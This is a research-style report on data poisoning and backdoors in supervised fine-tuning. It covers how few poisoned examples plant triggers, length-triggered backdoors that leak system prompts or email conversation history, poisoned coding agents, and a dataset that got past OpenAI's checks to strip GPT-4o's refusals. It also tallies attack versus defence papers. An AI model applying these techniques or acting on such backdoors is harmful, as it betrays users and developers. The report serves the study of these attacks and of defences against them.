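# Red teaming and blue teaming in supervised fine-tuning: why research on data poisoning favours attack over defence

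## How poisoned examples enter supervised fine-tuning

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers usually then train it further on pairs of prompts and desired answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT is called instruction tuning when the pairs span many kinds of instructions, so that the model learns to follow instructions in general.

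Anyone who can add examples to a supervised fine-tuning dataset can change how the finished model behaves. Adding or altering training examples for this purpose is called data poisoning. In this report, red teaming means attacking the fine-tuning stage to find its weaknesses, and blue teaming means trying to prevent such attacks, detect them or remove their effects. Attack research is ahead of defence research, partly because of how supervised fine-tuning works.

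### The loss on the answer

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, stresses that SFT has the same objective as pretraining, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer gives the model a prompt and the desired answer. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the preceding part of the answer. The loss is high where the model gave the actual next token a low probability. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats over the whole collection of examples, often several times.

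*Aegis* (2025), a paper on errors in systems of several AI agents, gives the loss in its usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D$ for the dataset, $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 on tokens of the answer and 0 elsewhere, so only the answer counts towards the loss. Including the prompt would waste training signal and could lead the model to memorise questions, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). An answer token with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so unexpected answers change the weights most.

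No term in the formula depends on who wrote the answer or whether it is true. Although the mask keeps the model from learning to produce prompts, its predictions still depend on them. If some feature of the prompt regularly accompanies some kind of answer, the model learns to give that kind of answer when the feature appears. This is how it learns to translate when a user asks for a translation, and how it learns a hidden rule from poisoned examples.

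### Where the examples come from

In early instruction tuning, people wrote most of the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that the fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote some of the prompts, and others came from customers trying out earlier models in OpenAI's web interface, capped at 200 per user. Other projects gathered data from many sources. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points to a Google model that drew on more than a thousand open datasets, and to Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection that invited anyone to submit tasks.

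Other models now do much of the writing. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe whose fine-tuning stage uses 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. The team used the records as released and commissioned no new human annotation, and several of the datasets contain answers generated by models such as DeepSeek-R1. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model's developers took some prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and replaced answers by older models with new ones from GPT-4.1. This would remove a poisoned answer but leave a poisoned prompt in place.

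Developers mostly check such collections for problems other than poisoning. Chang and colleagues describe screening for formatting, length and overlap with the benchmarks on which they report scores. The overlap tests removed 4,187 examples. A well-formatted poisoned example of acceptable length that resembled no benchmark question would pass all these checks.

### Why a few examples go a long way

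The best-known evidence that small fine-tuning sets have broad effects comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from community forums and the rest largely written by the team. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and fine-tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people.

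That explanation probably understates what fine-tuning can do. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a smaller model trained on 1,000 task-specific examples, in mathematics or multi-step question answering, did far better on that task than the same model trained on the LIMA set. A thousand examples can evidently improve a model's skill as well as its style. Which account is right hardly matters to an attacker, since a small amount of data has a lot of influence either way. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that the data efficiency of instruction tuning also lets an attacker poison it with few examples.

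This reasoning has a gap because the 1,000 LIMA examples were the whole training set, whereas an attacker's hundred have to compete with thousands of honest ones. Two smaller results from the same experiments are closer to the attacker's situation. Adding 30 dialogues to the 1,000 examples, about 3% of the total, greatly improved the model's handling of multi-turn conversations. And with only 13 examples of fully or partly refusing a bad request, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though some of that caution may have come from pretraining. In both cases, the rest of the training set had little of the same kind of input, so few examples taught the model to respond differently. An attacker can create the same conditions by targeting a kind of input that is rare in honest examples.

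### Backdoors, and answers that look right

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Early triggers were odd words or strings, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists topics, long templates, cues in another language and numerical vectors fed to the model in place of words. Under the broad definition used here, the task itself can also be the trigger. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies models that insert a chosen name, place or year whenever a user asks for a certain type of writing, but calls this attack trigger-free because the attacker plants no special pattern in the input.

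Poisoned examples also differ in how suspicious they look to someone reading the data. In a dirty-label attack, the answer may be plainly wrong, such as a scathing product review marked as positive. In a clean-label attack, every answer has to be correct. The attacker might add many favourable reviews of a product, all marked as positive, until the model connects the product's name with approval whatever the rest of the review says. Wan and colleagues note that clean-label examples can get past human annotators, and would still work if the developer discarded the answers and had its own staff write new ones. InstructGPT took prompts from customers and answers from contractors, so clean-label poisoning was more or less the only route open to outsiders.

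Terms such as "clean-label" come from classification, where each input has a right label, and they fit open-ended writing less well. For example, a story isn't wrong because it mentions a particular country. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, observe that papers treat clean-label as a yes-or-no property, largely because collecting human judgements on every altered example is laborious. They suggest measuring how far people disagree with the labels instead. They also point out that small edits can change the meaning of a text, since inserting the word "no" can reverse a sentence.

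### Who the attacker may be

An attacker who can only contribute data has the least power. Wan and colleagues assume someone who can place between 50 and 500 examples in a much larger pool and has no access to the model's weights. Sun and colleagues specify that such a person also has no access to the training algorithm, the order of the examples or the hidden instructions the model receives when in use. The defender, meaning the developer who assembles the pool, can examine every example and the full model, but does not know which examples are bad, what the trigger is or what behaviour to look for.

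An attacker who publishes a whole dataset or model has more control. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) points out that practitioners routinely download datasets and pretrained models for fine-tuning, so an attacker can upload either. The publisher of a dataset chooses every example in it, though the downloader can still read them all. The publisher of a model also controls the training procedure, and Fendley and colleagues reserve the term "model poisoning" for attacks that tamper with that procedure. Whoever downloads the model may receive only the weights, with no training data to screen. The same is true of adapters, such as the small matrices that LoRA, a popular and efficient fine-tuning method, adds and trains while leaving the original weights fixed. People share these matrices alone for others to attach to their own copy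 of the model.

The third possible attacker is a customer. Companies such as OpenAI let customers upload data and then fine-tune a model on it. In the setting described by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, the customer chooses the data, a share $p$ of which is harmful, but has no control over the training algorithm or its settings. The provider runs the training, can filter or modify the upload, and serves the finished model from its own machines. Some customers may upload harmful data deliberately, perhaps to embarrass the provider or expose it to legal liability, but Huang and colleagues think it is more common for customers to upload it without noticing.

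### Poisoning and harmful fine-tuning

The customer's case is called harmful fine-tuning. Usage varies, and Fendley and colleagues count any attack on the training or fine-tuning phase as poisoning, but harmful fine-tuning differs from third-party poisoning in who is working against whom. In third-party poisoning, a developer wants a sound model and an outsider corrupts the data, so the attacker has good reason to keep the behaviour hidden until the trigger appears. In harmful fine-tuning, the person who supplies the data also uses the model, so no trigger is necessary, and the model's refusals weaken generally. Li and colleagues call this weakening safety alignment drift, and add that a single attack can produce both drift and a backdoor.

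The difference affects what a defender knows in advance. A provider worried about harmful fine-tuning can describe the danger, which is compliant answers to harmful requests. Huang and colleagues report that defence research generally assumes the provider has a collection of such examples to design against, and they stress that these must differ from the attacker's examples for the test to be meaningful. A developer facing an unknown backdoor has no comparable description. Li and colleagues warn that a defence may fail or even backfire if it was prepared for a different bad behaviour from the one the attacker planted. A defence's success against harmful fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it would work against backdoors.

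### Red teams and blue teams

The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from war games. In Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States in its Cold War simulations. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. The term entered computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had teams probe classified systems. In AI, it now mostly refers to people questioning a finished model to draw out harmful answers, rather than attacking the data that trained it.

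According to *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, the red team should improve security by showing both the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. The blue team must defend against real or simulated attacks over a significant period and under realistic conditions. By this standard, publishing an attack without a working defence completes only part of the exercise.

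### Three points at which a defence can act

Before training, a defender can examine the examples and drop or rewrite suspicious ones. A model provider can also harden the model in advance, so that later training does less damage. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026), the provider does this without having seen the customer's data or knowing how much of it will be harmful. During training, the defender can change the procedure, for instance by restricting how far the weights may move. After training, the defender can test the model for signs of a backdoor and try to repair it.

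Huang and colleagues give two reasons why a provider does not repeat its safety training after each customer's upload. Repeating it for every request would be costly, and it could reduce the performance the customer paid for.

Surveys separate these points slightly differently. *Surgery* (2026), for example, classifies the filtering of harmful data as part of the fine-tuning stage rather than a step before it.

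### Measuring an attack

Let $M$ be the model after training on data that include poisoned examples, and let $s(M(x))$ equal 1 if its output on input $x$ shows the attacker's behaviour and 0 if not. Let $T$ be a set of test inputs that contain the trigger, and $C$ a set of ordinary ones. The attack success rate (ASR) on each is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{triggered}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T} s(M(x)), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C} s(M(x)).$$

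An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor needs a triggered rate near 1 and a clean rate near 0. Sun and colleagues call their version of the clean rate "spillover". Fendley and colleagues also allow $s$ to take values between 0 and 1, which suits behaviour that comes in degrees, such as rudeness.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly:

$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(x,y)\in C} \mathbf{1}[M(x)=y].$$

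For tasks without a single right answer, researchers use another quality score. Harmful fine-tuning may involve no trigger, so Huang and colleagues use both a harmful score, based on a classifier's judgments of the model's outputs, and accuracy on the customer's task.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned:

$$\text{Poison rate} = \frac{|D_{\text{poison}}|}{|D|}.$$

The number of poisoned examples can misstate how much they contribute to the loss, because the loss is summed over tokens and examples differ in length. In one of Sun and colleagues' set-ups, ten poisoned examples were added to 1,000 ordinary ones, making up about 1% of the examples but 1.8% of the tokens. The gap is much wider in the Rufus-Air collection, where mathematics and coding-agent data make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens that count towards the loss.

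Persistence is the triggered ASR after some further change $\delta$ to the model, such as more fine-tuning on clean data or an attempted repair:

$$\text{Persistence}_\delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{triggered}}(\delta(M)).$$

Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on 20,000 examples, 100 of which train it to recommend a certain product whenever a question touches on a certain topic (these numbers are invented). The company tests the model on 400 questions about that topic and 1,000 about other things. It then trains the model further on clean data and repeats the first test.

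| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 100 of 20,000 training examples | 0.5% |
| Triggered ASR | 340 of 400 questions on the topic | 85% |
| Clean ASR | 6 of 1,000 other questions | 0.6% |
| Clean accuracy | 812 of 1,000 other questions | 81.2% |
| Persistence after further training | 220 of 400 questions on the topic | 55% |

Each figure needs a point of comparison. If a model trained without the 100 examples recommends the product in 8 of the 400 cases anyway, then 2 points of the 85% are not due to the attack. If that model answers 820 of the 1,000 other questions correctly, the poisoning has lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The clean ASR shows that the behaviour is conditional. A model that recommended the product to everybody would also score well on the triggered test, but customers would soon complain. After further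 training, the success rate falls by 30 points to 55%, so the backdoor still works more than half the time.

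## What the attack research has shown

In most experiments on poisoned fine-tuning, researchers mix a chosen number of poisoned examples into an ordinary dataset, train a model on the mixture, and compare its answers with and without the trigger. The success rates are often high, but they depend heavily on the model, the target behaviour and what the researchers count as success. When one team re-ran several published attacks under the same conditions in 2026, some worked well and others hardly worked.

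### How many examples an attack needs

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 language model that had 770 million to 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Their main training set combined ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half for judging sentiment and half for spotting toxic comments. They added poisoned examples to five of the ten to make the models treat any text mentioning a certain film character as positive. They tested the models on negative texts that mentioned the character, taken from thirteen tasks that were not in the training set.

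With 100 dirty-label poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the set, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of these texts as positive. With clean-label examples, the rate was 55.6% for 100 examples, 71.6% for 200 and 77.6% for 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

A poison rate of 2% would be hard to achieve in a large collection. In the Rufus-Air recipe, which has 9.01 million examples, an attacker would need about 180,000 poisoned ones. The difficulty of an attack therefore depends heavily on whether it requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples.

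Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the training data. Their main result was that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. They varied the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and shuffled the poisoned examples in at random. The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model saw.

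The same pattern held for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In one test, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula to describe the Llama results, and arrived at

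$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 0.86, whatever the value of $n$. By this formula, an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only three or four more poisoned ones to reach the same success rate. The team warns that many other formulas would fit about as well within the range they tested, so it would be unwise to apply this one to a dataset of millions.

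The experiment's design probably helps explain the result. As with the 13 refusals in the LIMA set, little else in the data counteracted the poisoned examples, since the added ordinary examples contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests. The dataset also included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, always in the same number as the poisoned examples, but these mainly teach the model to refuse when the trigger is absent. If the trigger were a popular topic that clean examples also covered, more clean data might well weaken the attack.

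The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on how the developer trains the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. The order of the training examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. When they all came last, 100 were enough for the attack to work but 20 were not. Random shuffling, which is common practice, gave the attacker the best results.

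The resulting backdoors can be precise. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93% of requests that carried a phrase similar to the trigger. Its score on an easy science test was 75%, down from 95% for the original model. The ordinary fine-tuning data probably caused this drop, rather than the poison, because a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples scored only 50%.

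### What the examples can teach

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried something more ambitious than turning one name into a sign of approval. They tried to make a model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared. They trained on 756 kinds of task and tested on 119 others. With the more effective of their two methods, the trigger lowered scores by an average of 39.3 points, and the model's answers to triggered inputs averaged two characters, while the correct answers averaged 28. The attack worked only if the poisoned examples were spread across many tasks. With all 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, the model lost 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost on the same altered texts. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, the loss was between 42.9 and 46 points. An attacker who can poison only one or two datasets is therefore much less effective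 than the total number of poisoned examples would suggest.

Later attacks produced subtler behaviour. AutoPoison, the attack from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, replaces the answers in some training examples so that the model mentions a chosen brand or refuses ordinary requests, without needing a trigger. Virtual prompt injection (VPI), which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2023, ties the behaviour to a topic. For instance, the model might write negatively about one politician, as if every question about that person came with a hidden instruction to do so. This suits an attacker who has no contact with the model's users, because the users will raise the topic themselves.

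In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed that the length of an input can trigger a backdoor without any special trigger words. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which process tokens in parallel and so need separate information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This information also reflects the input's length, so a model can learn to behave differently once the length passes a threshold. In their experiments, as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to create a reliable backdoor. To rule out simpler explanations, they altered the position information in a poisoned model and found that the backdoor depended on where tokens stood relative to one another. Extra padding that the model ignores did not cause the effect.

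Wen and colleagues used this trigger to make models reveal their system prompt, the hidden instructions a company writes to turn a general model into its own product. The models also revealed system prompts that were not in their training data. The researchers also describe a backdoor that activates itself, because a conversation gets longer with every message and an innocent user can cross the threshold without typing anything unusual. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that in one demonstration the model tried to email out the conversation history in 75% of trials once the conversation was more than several hundred tokens long. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and it would be less dangerous if the software asked a person to confirm each email.

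According to Help Net Security, the length backdoor still worked roughly 40% of the time after substantial further training on an unrelated task. Souly and colleagues found a near-zero rate after 100,000 clean examples, but the models, behaviours and amounts of training all differed, so the comparison does not show that length triggers are especially hard to remove. Given these results, a company cannot count on its own clean data to remove a backdoor from a model it has downloaded.

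A defender might spot such an attack even though the triggering inputs are ordinary text. A poisoned example that teaches a model to reveal its system prompt has that prompt in the answer, where a careful reader might notice it. A defender who suspects a length trigger can also ask the same question at different lengths and compare the replies, but it is difficult to think of length as a possible trigger in the first place.

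Poisoning can do more harm when the model can act. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team, describes how attackers can use poisoned datasets and models to hijack coding agents. The consequences include remote code execution, in which the attacker's commands run on someone else's computer. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, ServiceNow tested three ways into the supply chain for AI agents. The most direct was to pair a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action in the fine-tuning data.

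### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Wan and colleagues found that the effect of model size depended on the attack. In the sentiment attack, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many triggered errors as the 770-million-parameter model. In the attack on arbitrary tasks, the smallest model lost 36.9 points, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested data poisoning on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned, and measured how much bad behaviour it had learned after each of five epochs (passes through the data). In one set, the poisoned examples were compliant answers to harmful requests. In another, they were hostile answers about a politician, to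 represent news data that a company had curated carelessly. In the third, they taught the model to write insecure code if the prompt gave one year and safe code if it gave another.

Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour on average. After five epochs, the trend was statistically significant for the harmful requests (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the insecure code (p = 0.129). The effect was moderate. On the harmful requests, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the analysis used natural logarithms.

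Only the insecure-code set contained a backdoor as defined earlier. The clearest trend came from the harmful-request set, which is a case of harmful fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that larger models lose their refusals more easily, and weaker evidence that they learn hidden triggers more easily.

Google's Gemma 2 series also went against the trend. Its larger versions appeared to be less vulnerable, particularly on the harmful requests and the political bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend becomes significant for all three datasets in nearly every epoch, but dropping the one exception after seeing the results can make a trend look stronger than it is.

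Bowen and colleagues considered two explanations for why larger models are generally more vulnerable to poisoning. One is that larger models learn more from each example, good or bad. The other is that their safety training is easier to remove. If the second is right, the trend should be steeper for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour, but Bowen and colleagues leave that test to others.

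The leading commercial models of 2024 were vulnerable to poisoning, whatever the effect of model size. Bowen and colleagues got past OpenAI's checks with a dataset that was 98% harmless. GPT-4o refused 94% of their harmful test prompts before it was fine-tuned on this dataset and 4% afterwards. One of the researchers thought of the method in a morning and implemented it in an afternoon.

The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models could be more exposed to poisoning even if they learn no faster from each poisoned example. Developers usually train larger models on more data, and if the number of examples an attacker needs stays about the same, a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to put them.

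### Which attacks still work when someone else runs them

These teams used different models, data and scoring methods, so their success rates are hard to compare. Li and colleagues re-ran several published attacks using the same software and hardware (two consumer graphics cards). They mainly tested three base models (models without instruction tuning) from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1, 3 and 4 billion parameters. For some attacks, they also tested instruction-tuned versions of the two larger models.

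Two attacks in the table have not come up so far. BackdoorUnalign trains a model to comply with harmful requests when a long passage of trigger text is present. BadAgent trains a computer-operating agent to run a malicious command. Each range covers all the models Li and colleagues tested with that attack.

| Attack and intended behaviour | Poison rate | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
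| Virtual prompt injection: insert a line of code | 1% | 64.5–71.5% | 1–1.5% |
| Virtual prompt injection: write negatively about a politician | 1% | 0% | not reported |
| AutoPoison: mention a brand | 10% | no trigger used | 4–7.4% |
| AutoPoison: refuse ordinary requests | 10% | no trigger used | 24.4–27% |
| BackdoorUnalign: comply with harmful requests | 4.5% | 56–96% | 0–78% |
| BadAgent: run a malicious command | 50% | 100% | 5–100% |
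| BadAgent: run a malicious command | 16.6% | 0–90% | 0–35% |

The code version of virtual prompt injection is the clearest success. Poisoning about 520 of the 52,000 training examples produced the attacker's intended behaviour in roughly two thirds of the relevant answers and almost no others.

In the sentiment version, Li and colleagues tried to make the models write negatively about a politician, but none of the triggered answers were negative. About 70% were positive, compared with at most 0.5% of answers on similar topics. The original experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter model, had produced negative answers in 44.5% of cases. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 64 to 72% for the whole attack, which counts the shift toward positive answers as a success.

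They offer two possible reasons. They used GPT-5.1 to write the poisoned examples, where the original team had used an older OpenAI model, and the newer model may have produced more favourable text than they asked for. They also used GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4 to judge the answers, which may score them differently. The first reason seems more likely to explain a complete reversal. If the poisoned answers were favourable, the training worked and the attacker's preparation failed. Scoring the poisoned examples for sentiment would settle the matter with little effort.

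In AutoPoison's brand attack, some 5,200 poisoned examples got the brand into only 4 to 7.4% of answers. Li and colleagues conclude that it is much harder to change a model's behaviour everywhere than under a certain condition. A simpler explanation may be that nothing in the prompt separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, so the training loss favours a model that mentions the brand about as often as the data do, in one answer out of ten. On that view, the attack achieved roughly what one should expect, and the poison rate would matter for attacks without a trigger, even though backdoors depend on the number of examples. The refusal attack fits this explanation less well, because the models refused about a quarter of ordinary requests after seeing refusals in only a tenth of the data.

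BackdoorUnalign's widest gap between models arose because the 1-billion-parameter base model had no safety training, which left the attack little to switch off. It complied with 84% of harmful requests with the trigger and 78% without it. The 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama complied with 82% with the trigger and 0% without it, which shows a real backdoor because compliance depended on the trigger.

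When half the training examples were poisoned with BadAgent, every model ran the malicious command when the trigger was present, but all except the smallest also ran it in at least 70% of cases without the trigger, which a developer would soon notice. When the number of poisoned examples was cut from 156 to 31, the smallest model learned a nearly perfect backdoor and the 4-billion-parameter base model learned nothing. The number of clean examples stayed at 156, so both the number and the share of poisoned examples fell, and the comparison cannot show which made the difference.

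Li and colleagues poisoned either the English or the Chinese part of a three-language dataset, and the attack's success rate in the other languages was zero in all 24 combinations of model, method and language. An earlier paper had reported that poisoning the data in one or two languages could plant the behaviour in more than ten others, usually with success rates above 90%, on the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM and on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suspect that small models represent different languages too separately for the behaviour to spread, and the earlier paper did find much more transfer in larger versions of BLOOM. Some of the zeros are weak evidence against transfer, because after English poisoning the 3-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in at most 1% of its English answers, which left almost nothing to transfer. The Chinese results are more informative because the attack worked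 better in Chinese.

Not every re-run made the attacks look weaker. Li and colleagues trained the two instruction-tuned models on ten harmless questions and answers, using a published harmful fine-tuning method that exploits overfitting. The Llama model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 74% to 6%, and the Qwen model's fell from 100% to 22%.

Success rates showed no steady trend with size across the 1-, 3- and 4-billion-parameter models. This does not contradict Bowen and colleagues. By their estimate for harmful requests, a fourfold increase in size would raise the score by only about 0.09, and a comparison of three models from two families could easily miss an effect that small. With only 200 prompts per model, the difference between 64.5% and 71.5% in the code attack could be due to chance.

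Model size may still explain some of the gaps between the re-runs and the original papers. The original BadAgent experiments used models of 6 to 13 billion parameters and trained them with variants of LoRA. Li and colleagues could not plant the backdoor in their smaller models that way and had to train all the weights instead. But size cannot explain every gap, because BadEdit, which alters a model's weights directly, had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, a much older model, and reached at most 40% on these newer ones. Li and colleagues think the edits may fade as they pass through the extra layers of a deeper network.

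The re-runs changed several things at once, including the models, the training software and sometimes the source of the poisoned data or the judge, so their results do not show which change mattered most. Repeating an attack on its original model and then changing one thing at a time would show whether the attack's success depends on the model or on details of the set-up that the first team happened to get right.

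## How large the imbalance between attack and defence research is

Researchers who study poisoned fine-tuning often complain that defence has fallen behind. Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, call blue teaming against data poisoning "notably inadequate". Counts of published papers in AI security as a whole show between 1.1 and 2 attack papers for every defence paper. None of these counts covers supervised fine-tuning separately, so the size of the gap there is partly guesswork.

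### What the complaint rests on

The first version of the paper, from February 2024, presented an attack and no defence. The second version, from October, added the "notably inadequate" sentence and two defences. One defence adds clean examples to the prompt, and the other trains the poisoned model further on clean data. Authors who propose a defence have a reason to describe existing ones as poor.

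Qiang and colleagues support the sentence only briefly, without counting papers. They cite two defences from 2020 and 2021 that look for suspicious words, and judge them less effective on large instruction-tuning datasets and against stealthier attacks. They also cite a 2023 method that corrects a poisoned model while it is in use, which inspired their own first defence.

A third version, retitled *Learning to Poison Large Language Models for Downstream Manipulation* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), followed in May 2025 with the first two authors in the opposite order. Its abstract refers to supervised fine-tuning instead of instruction tuning. The broader term makes the problem sound bigger, but the abstract lists the same attack, tasks and two defences as before.

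Fendley and colleagues made similar remarks in their 2025 review. They call defences against complex triggers, such as unusual sentence structures, "under-studied", and add that many papers develop defences specific to their own attack. Their remarks carry more weight because they had no defence of their own to promote.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, write that defences for instruction-tuned models "remain underexplored" and that most existing ones were built for classification. They too were introducing a defence, which plants its own harmless triggers and then trains the model to ignore them. Their choice of baselines is stronger evidence of a shortage than their statement. They compared their method with plain fine-tuning on clean data and with two defences published in 2021 and 2022, before the attack by Wan and colleagues. Researchers often stick with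 familiar baselines, but they would probably have picked something newer if many suitable defences had existed.

### Counting attack and defence papers

The most careful attempt to measure the imbalance is Zhang's *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026). Zhang started with 16 systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) papers, mostly from leading security conferences, which organise existing research on an established topic. Each relevant work in their bibliographies was labelled by its main contribution. Papers counted as attack if they found, demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a weakness, and as defence if they offered a way to prevent, detect, reduce or rule out such exploitation. Zhang left out surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no clear main contribution. After duplicates were removed, 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers remained,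 a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

The imbalance varies widely between topics. Zhang reports that attack papers outnumber defence papers in 11 of the 16 bibliographies, although the figures in the appendix show 12, including one with a margin of only 28 to 26. An SoK on black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. At the other extreme, an SoK on certified robustness, which means mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input will not alter the output, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers.

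These extremes mostly reflect what the SoKs are about. The five with the highest ratios are each about a particular kind of attack. Of the four in which defence leads, three are about a defensive method: certified robustness, differential privacy (which limits what a model reveals about any individual in its data) and guardrails against jailbreaks. A paper about attacks will tend to cite attacks, so the overall ratio depends on which topics have an SoK.

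The table below shows how much this matters, using ratios recalculated from Zhang's appendix. Only the first row is Zhang's own total. The other rows include duplicates because the appendix gives only a separate count for each bibliography.

| Bibliographies included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 SoKs, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 SoKs | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
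| Without the SoK on black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the SoK on certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| 15 further surveys | 627 | 374 | 1.68 |

Leaving out a single SoK can move the ratio to 1.10 or 1.92. SoKs on broader subjects may be a better guide. A general 2018 SoK on security and privacy in machine learning cites 40 attack papers and 22 defence papers, a ratio of 1.8. Another, on how different defences interfere with each other, cites 78 attack papers and 60 defence papers, a ratio of 1.3.

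The last row of the table comes from a second sample, of survey papers on topics such as deepfakes and speech recognition. Zhang gives an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper for 21 surveys, but could calculate a ratio for only 15 of them. Averaging ratios also skews the result towards attack. If one survey had twice as many attack papers as defence papers and another had half as many, their average ratio would be 1.25, although the two cancel out. Pooling the papers from the 15 surveys gives a ratio of 1.68. The average also omits a survey of machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data) with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Including it would lower the pooled ratio to 1.45.

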